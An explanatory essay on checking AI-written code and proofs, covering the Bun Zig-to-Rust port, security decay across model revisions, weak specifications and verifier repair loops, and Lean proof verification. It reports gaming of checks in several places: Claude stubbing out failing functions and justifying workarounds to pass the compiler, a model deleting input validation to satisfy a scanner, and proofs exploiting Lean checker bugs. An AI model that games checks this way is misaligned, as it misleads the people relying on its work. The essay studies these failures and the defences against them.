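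Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and a long history of memory bugs. Zig programmers must release memory themselves. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler reports many of these mistakes as errors. He wanted a mechanical translation that kept the old structure, so that he could check the result with the existing tests.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Other Claude instances worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the instances translated all 1,448. For each file, one instance wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner told them not to run the compiler while writing, because it was too slow with so many instances on one machine. At this stage, none of the code worked.

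The old code compiled as a single unit. Sumner wanted about 100 crates, which are units that Rust compiles separately, but some parts depended on each other in circles. Once Claude had untangled them, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sixty-four Claude instances shared the work, in 16 groups of four:

1. A script ran the compiler's checks on a crate, sorted the errors by file and saved them.
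2. One instance in the group fixed the errors.
3. Two more reviewed the changes and looked for reasons why they were wrong.
4. The fourth applied the reviewers' corrections.

The script ran the compiler only at the start of each pass so that the instances wouldn't interfere with each other. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the errors were gone after about 12 hours, mostly overnight.

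At one point, Claude responded to an instruction to get all the crates to compile by stubbing out the functions that had errors. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, rather than correcting the stubs by hand, and both behaviors had stopped a few hours later. The compiler would have accepted the stubs, so the project depended on a person reading the output and noticing them.

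Another shortcut is to switch to raw pointers. Rust's borrow checker doesn't track them, so the switch can remove a borrow error along with the checker's protection. In the translation guide, which Gergely quotes, the instances were told not to use raw pointers just to suppress borrow errors.

The reviewing instances also caught bugs in code that compiled. Each reviewer received only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and had to assume that the changes were wrong. Sumner presents three of these bugs, all in code that looked plausible. In one, the Rust code called a C library to close a connection to another process. The library does this a moment later and needs the connection's memory until then, but Rust released the memory at the end of the block. The library would have used the released memory and then released it again. Sumner had chosen Rust to prevent this kind of mistake,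 but the compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

After the crates passed the compiler's checks, the program still had link errors, and once Claude had fixed those, the program crashed on startup. The Claude instances then worked through Bun's commands and finally its test suite, which contains more than a million individual checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

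Sumner merged the port after 11 days, when every test passed on all six platforms. He confirmed that the tests had actually run and tried several commands himself. The code had to compile, but he based the decision to merge on the tests. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

### Bugs found after the merge

By July, users and developers had found 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Sumner describes four:

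- A line that registered a file for automatic reloading stood inside an assertion, a check meant for developers. Zig runs such a line in every build, but the Rust version left it out of the released program. Reloading then failed in some projects.
- Zig ignored an extra byte at the end of certain text data. The Rust version crashed on it.
- Bun adds colour to its output by replacing short markers in the text. The Rust version also looked for markers in the text it had just inserted, so the package name `oxfmt` came out as `oxfmtr`.
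- The port had left a placeholder value of 64 for the size of a storage block, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

The last bug resembles the stubbed functions on a smaller scale. The compiler accepted the placeholder value 64 because it has the right type. The reviewers and the whole test suite also missed it, although the comment next to it labeled it as a placeholder.

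Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, doubts that the tests were good enough to justify the merge. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should catch everything in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. He also disputes several of Sumner's claims about the rewrite's benefits. Zig had long supported the optimisation that Sumner credits for the higher speed, and much of the work that made the program smaller had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner's post implies that the team had been fuzzing the Zig version, but Kelley says the team told him it wasn't fuzzing anything. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner and is defending his own language, but his technical points don't depend on that.

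His question about the tests is a good one, because the old bugs had survived where no test covered them, and new bugs could survive for the same reason. The 19 regressions show that some did. Two Claude instances reviewed every line and Sumner read many parts himself, so "unreviewed" is too strong, but people did not check most of the code.

On the other hand, 19 known bugs is few for a program of this size, and Kelley concedes he hadn't thought the technology was ready for such a port. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The team also began fuzzing Bun's parsers continuously. By July the fuzzing had run them 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. According to Willison (2026), the first stable release with the Rust code followed in late August.

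Gergely thinks others could repeat the port if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code, a large budget and an extremely robust test suite. Few projects have over a million checks that work in any implementation language. Without those checks, Sumner would have had little evidence about what the program did, even with 16,000 compiler errors fixed.

### Security over repeated rounds

Security flaws are easy to miss because a program can do everything the user asked and still be open to attack. Kadam tested current models on SusVibes, a benchmark based on real projects, and found that the strongest agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

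Repeated revision can make code less secure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten secure programs in C and Java and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times for each of four kinds of request. Security tools and human reviewers looked for flaws after every round. The average number of flaws per program rose from 2.1 in the first two rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, requests for speed led to 124, and even requests to improve security led to 38. In one series, the model removed a memory bounds check in the first round to make the code faster.

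For these requests, the model had to change working code without compiler feedback. Repairing a compile error is a narrower task, so the study's findings apply better to an agent that keeps extending a program than to a loop that only makes it compile.

One remedy is to run a security scanner after each round and reject revisions with new flaws. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-Nano over ten rounds, using Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for known dangerous patterns. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the first and last versions for security problems that the scanner had missed.

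| Check after each revision | Series that ended with more serious flaws, according to the scanner | Series that ended with more security problems, according to the reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner and tests | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

With the scanner as a gate, no series got worse by the scanner's measure, but more got worse according to the reviewing model. In one example, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted the function that validated user input. The remaining code matched no dangerous pattern, so the scanner reported nothing. A compiler would also have accepted the change, as long as no other code called the function.

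Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a passed scan as proof of safety and then made larger changes. Their data barely support this, because the total amount of changed code was almost the same with and without the scanner. The percentages fit 96 series per method, so the increase from 12.5% to 20.8% would be a rise from 12 series to 20, which could be chance. The evidence that the scanner missed real problems is stronger than the evidence that it caused them.

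The paper's own system lists the functions and patterns that protect a program, such as input validation and permission checks, and rejects any revision that removes an important one. It also runs the tests and the scanner and limits the size of each change. With these restrictions, it completed only 77% of the requested revisions.

Generated code becomes more secure when the feedback is about security. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), between a quarter and a third of the programs that five models first wrote had vulnerabilities. Asking the models to reflect on the feedback and revise their code helped most in the first round. QwenCoder's share of secure programs rose from about 73% to just over 80%, and it introduced new flaws in fewer than 1% of cases. Later rounds added little and occasionally undid earlier repairs.

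Some loops combine the compiler with security tools. In *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) returned compiler errors to the model along with reports from the security scanner CodeQL and from KLEE, which explores the possible paths through a program. They also gave the model examples of earlier successful repairs. The rate of critical security defects in code from CodeLlama 7B fell from 58.55% to 22.19%. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026) used a similar method on 5,000 C tasks, and the same model's rate of security defects fell from 49% to 19%. The number of errors CodeQL reported fell from 15,088 to 2,463.

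Part of that evidence comes from CodeQL, the tool that guided the repairs, so a model that learned to avoid the patterns CodeQL flags would score well whether or not its code was safer. Kadam's experiments suggest this is a real concern. He compared loops that use a code analyser with best-of-n sampling, which generates several programs and keeps the one a ranking program scores highest. He gave both methods the same number of model calls. The loop was clearly better only on the number of issues its own analyser counted. A language model acting as judge rated the loop's code lower for every model tested.

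## Whether tests, specifications and proofs close the gap

Unlike a compiler, some checkers receive part of the user's request, as test cases or as a specification (a precise statement of what the program must do). The table orders five kinds of checker by how much we can conclude about a program that passes.

| Checker | What acceptance establishes | What a typical diagnostic contains | Who supplies the rules |
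|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text follows the grammar | A line number and an unexpected symbol | The designers of the language |
| Type checker | Every name exists and the types fit | Two conflicting types and the place where they meet | The designers of the language |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the chosen inputs | An input, the expected result and the actual one | Whoever writes the tests |
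| Program verifier (Dafny, Verus) | The program meets its specification on every permitted input | The condition that the verifier couldn't prove | Whoever writes the specification |
| Proof assistant (Lean) | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The goal still to prove and the facts available | Whoever writes the statement |

Tests, specifications and proofs all need somebody to express each new task in a form that a program can evaluate. Tests also leave gaps, as the bugs in the Bun port showed.

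A program verifier checks a program for every permitted input. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for a subset of Rust. The programmer adds preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which the result must satisfy. The verifier converts the code and these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them, no permitted input can produce a result that violates the postconditions. If the solver fails, the program may be wrong or the solver may need more help, so a rejection is less informative than one from a compiler.

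With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean is also a programming language, so the statement being proved can be about a program or about pure mathematics.

### An incomplete specification for sorting

Suppose a user wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and the specification requires only that the output is in order. In Dafny, a model could answer like this:

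```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition. It requires that no element in the output `b` is larger than a later one. The function always returns an empty list, which has no two elements to compare, so the condition holds and Dafny accepts the program.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, since a list of zeros would pass. It isn't enough to add that the same numbers must occur in both lists either, because 1, 1, 2 could become 1, 2, 2. The specification has to cover how often each number occurs, which Dafny can express with a multiset:

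```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With this line added, Dafny rejects the empty list and reports that it could not prove the postcondition. The two conditions together allow only one output for whole numbers, but for customer records sorted by date, they would still allow two records with the same date to appear in either order.

A single test checking that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3 would also have exposed the empty list. A test specifies the whole output for one input, while the first specification only partly constrained the output but applied to every input.

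Real specifications can have similar gaps. Leonardo de Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean, the proof assistant he created. The AI then proved that, in the converted library, compressing any data of less than 2^30 bytes (about a gigabyte) and then decompressing it returns the original data. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The converted library also passed the test suite, which is separate evidence that it does more than copy its input.

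Models can write the specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study existing code, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean, with almost no human work. On three codebases, the agents produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Finding the bugs is useful whoever wrote the specifications. The number of theorems is weaker evidence, because it would include a theorem showing that a sorting function puts its output in order, even if nothing showed that the output kept all the input's elements.

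### Checking code, specification and description against each other

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), a system built on GPT-4, was an early attempt to detect incomplete specifications automatically. It starts with a program that has three parts: the code, formal annotations (preconditions and postconditions) and a description in plain English. It compares every pair of parts in both directions, which gives six checks. In five of them, GPT-4 receives only one part and has to reconstruct another from it.

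| Check | What GPT-4 writes | What decides whether the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Code meets annotations | Nothing | Dafny's verifier |
| Annotations to code | New code | Whether old and new code agree on five inputs |
| Description to code | New code | Whether old and new code agree on five inputs |
| Description to annotations | New annotations | Whether Dafny can prove the old and new annotations equivalent |
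| Annotations to description | A new description | GPT-4's opinion on whether the two descriptions match |
| Code to description | A new description | GPT-4's opinion on whether the two descriptions match |

The second check is meant to catch specifications like the one for sorting. If the annotations require only an ordered output, code written from them alone may differ from the original. The system also renames the function `foo` so that GPT-4 can't guess its purpose from the name.

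Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook programs and made four faulty versions of each, for example by weakening the annotations. All 240 faulty versions passed Dafny's verifier. Clover rejected every one of them and accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, or 52 with ten tries at each check. It also found six faulty programs in an existing collection, one of which had postconditions that were too weak.

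The checks that relied on GPT-4's judgment were the most lenient. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 often missed omitted or added information as long as two descriptions didn't contradict each other. In 60 cases where only the annotations were too weak, comparing descriptions caught 13, with ten tries for each check. Rebuilding the code caught 16, probably because a model given an incomplete specification tends to write the usual program anyway. Having Dafny compare two sets of annotations caught all 60, although GPT-4 had to write one of the sets.

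No check compares the description, the annotations or the code with what the user had in mind. If all three have the same omission, they agree with each other and can pass. The programs were also very small, each with a single function.

### A repair loop around a program verifier

A verifier often rejects a correct program because it lacks a loop invariant. The invariant must hold before the loop starts, and each pass must preserve it. When the loop ends, the invariant must imply the property the programmer wants to prove.

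Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, built a repair loop for this task, called LORIS. In their main example, a variable `a` starts at 0, and a counter `j` runs from 1 to `m`. Each pass adds 1 to `a` or subtracts 1 from it, so `a` must end up between −m and m. The model proposed two invariants:

- `a` lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1.
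- `j` is at least 1.

Both are true, but they aren't enough. When the loop ends, the verifier can prove only that `j` is greater than `m`, which allows values such as `m + 100`. The invariants need the upper bound `j ≤ m + 1`.

When the model was told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the first one with the desired result, that `a` lies between −m and m. A pass through the loop need not preserve that, because `a` could go from m to m + 1. LORIS gives more precise feedback:

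1. The verifier Frama-C checks the C program with the proposed invariants and reports which condition failed.
2. The model writes a step-by-step proof of that condition in English.
3. In a separate session, a model translates each step into a logical implication.
4. A solver tests the implications. Here it finds that j > m does not imply j = m + 1.
5. The model receives the faulty step and proposes new invariants, which go back to Frama-C.

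In the example, the model then added the missing bound and Frama-C accepted the result.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 small C programs in at least one of five runs. Two earlier systems, which give the model counterexamples (values for which its invariants fail), solved 414 and 409 under the same limits on time and tokens. For 140 of the 445 programs, GPT-4.1's first answer failed in all five runs and it succeeded only after feedback. Li and colleagues didn't compare this with resampling without feedback on the same budget, so more first attempts might also have solved some of the 140.

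The translation in step 3 isn't always accurate. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 of them faithful (83.3%). A mistranslation can waste a round, but Frama-C still determines whether verification succeeds.

### Repairing proofs with Lean's error messages

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs and to repair them using Lean's error messages. They gave it 32 runs at each of the 244 competition problems in the test half of MiniF2F. It solved 88.1% when each run was a single proof, and 90.4% when each run could include two repair rounds. On PutnamBench, which has 644 problems from a university competition, repair raised the number solved from 43 to 57.

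A run with two repairs contains up to three proofs, so 32 runs contain up to 96. Without repair, 128 fresh proofs per problem solved 90.5% of MiniF2F. Two rounds of repair therefore did about as well per proof as sampling fresh proofs, and probably better per token, because the limit was 40,000 tokens for a run with repairs and 30,000 for a single fresh proof.

The advantage was much clearer with five repair rounds and room for longer prompts. The model then solved 92.7% of the problems on average in 32 runs, while 8,192 fresh proofs per problem solved 92.2%. Removing the error messages from the prompt lowered the score significantly, so the model was using their content.

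Repair worked far better here than in Li and Li's experiments with Lean, where it did no better than starting again. Training may explain much of the difference, because half of the inputs in Goedel-Prover's reinforcement learning were failed proofs to repair. Li and Li had also chosen unusually hard problems.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much code in a day, but the Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

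- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- The proof is valid according to several independent checkers.

Programs can settle the last three, and only the first needs human judgement. Here experts had already done that work. The statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and takes up a couple of lines. It requires every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, to have a real part of ½. It also excludes the point 1, where the mathematical function has no value, because functions in Lean have a value everywhere.

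To confirm the third point, the community put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two tools then compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code. This rules out a proof that redefines a term and proves something easier.

The short statement depends on many definitions. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks for this theorem and four related ones. The five statements and everything they depend on contain 51,692 declarations (definitions and lemmas), while the full proof contains 1,468,418. People could rely on Mathlib's earlier review for the declarations behind the statements.

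### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

Other statements have had less scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean statement is that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. It compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

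A false statement does little harm because it has no valid proof, but a model can prove an overly weak one, and Lean will accept the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, some with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily assume it did.

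Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

Models have had high error rates when translating statements from ordinary language into formal ones. Lin and colleagues report that people who examined a sample of unsolved problems from an older training set found over 80% wrongly formalised. That figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because mistranslated problems are often impossible to prove and so more likely to remain unsolved. The team then trained a better translator. On 300 competition problems, 228 of its translations passed, compared with 161 for an earlier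 system. These counts may overstate the accuracy, because the team's usual check combined Lean's result with a language model's assessment of the meaning.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise a different problem. A model that translates a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it, even if the formal statement is right. The theorem is then proved, but the written proof may still be wrong. They show such a mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't predict how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

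The same distinction matters less for software. A user who wants a sorting function needs code that meets the right specification, and usually doesn't care whether the proof follows the model's explanation.

### Proofs that exploit the proof checker

A proof can also pass because of a weakness in Lean itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and recommends stricter checks for them.

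The simplest trick is to assume what you are supposed to prove. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, much as `todo!()` does for missing code in Rust. A file can also declare new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing everything a theorem assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a subtler trick. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original. Lean's `native_decide` option lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, and the firm used it to prove that the same piece of text was both empty and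 not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on the compiler being correct, through an extra axiom that `#print axioms` listed. Alpöge's code used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the mismatch, but Sutherland's log lists only the three standard axioms, so Alpöge's proof can't have exploited the mismatch.

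Bugs in the kernel are more serious because the list of axioms doesn't reveal them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

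The value of a second checker is disputed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who develops the rival system Isabelle, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares a second checker to towing a spare car in case the first breaks down, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He would rather keep the kernel smaller, as systems like Isabelle do, though he admits that they have had kernel bugs too.

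De Moura answers that fooling both checkers required two separate bugs. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so users with current versions were better protected than the episode suggests.

Lean's developers have since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a proof and rechecks it with several kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof. A compiler bug could also affect con-leche, so the developers made a second version in Rust, called con-ron.

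A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole Riemann proof in just over three minutes. The versions bundled with Lean had declined to check it because they didn't support one of its type definitions. Declining a correct proof is inconvenient, but it doesn't lead anyone to accept a false theorem.

Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. But the known exploits show that this is possible, and a loop that runs until Lean accepts a proof would return one that exploits a bug as a success.

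### Unverified code around a verified core

A verified program usually depends on code that no proof covers. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, examined this in Axon, a compiler for a small language that a coding agent wrote under human supervision. Its core has a proof in Lean that the compiled program behaves like the original. Three parts lie outside the proof:

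- the parser, which reads the program's text
- the printer, which writes the finished assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions
- the machine model, a formal description of what each instruction does

The proof holds for the machine that the model describes. If the model is wrong, or the printer writes a different instruction from the one the core selected, the compiled program can give wrong results even though every theorem is true.

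Rinard's system generated random sequences of instructions, calculated their effect with the machine model, and ran the printed code on a real processor. In the first half hour, 82% of 8,200 tests exposed a defect, and these failures came from a handful of causes. For some instructions, the printer ignored the register (a storage slot in the processor) that the core had chosen and always used the same one. The machine model compared decimal numbers as if they were integers, which reversed the order of negative ones.

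The high failure rate partly reflects the tests, which deliberately used extreme values and every instruction the compiler could produce. The original developers had tested Axon only on a small set of benchmark programs. The parser could not read back any of 13.77 million programs that Axon's own tools had written out.

Inside the core, the proofs worked as intended. One of Axon's optimisation steps sometimes put two values in the same register, so that one overwrote the other. Each optimisation step has to supply a certificate, a formal argument that the program's behaviour hasn't changed, and a verified checker examines it. The checker rejected the faulty certificate, so Axon discarded the optimisation and compiled the program correctly without it.

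Coding agents then repaired all the defects, using the failed tests as diagnostics. Five repairs to the printer and the machine model cost about $19 in total at public prices, and the next 4,600 random tests found no more defects. One of the five changed how the model compares decimal numbers, so the agent had to update the correctness proofs. Lean could check those proofs, but only tests on the processor could show that the new model was closer to the real machine.
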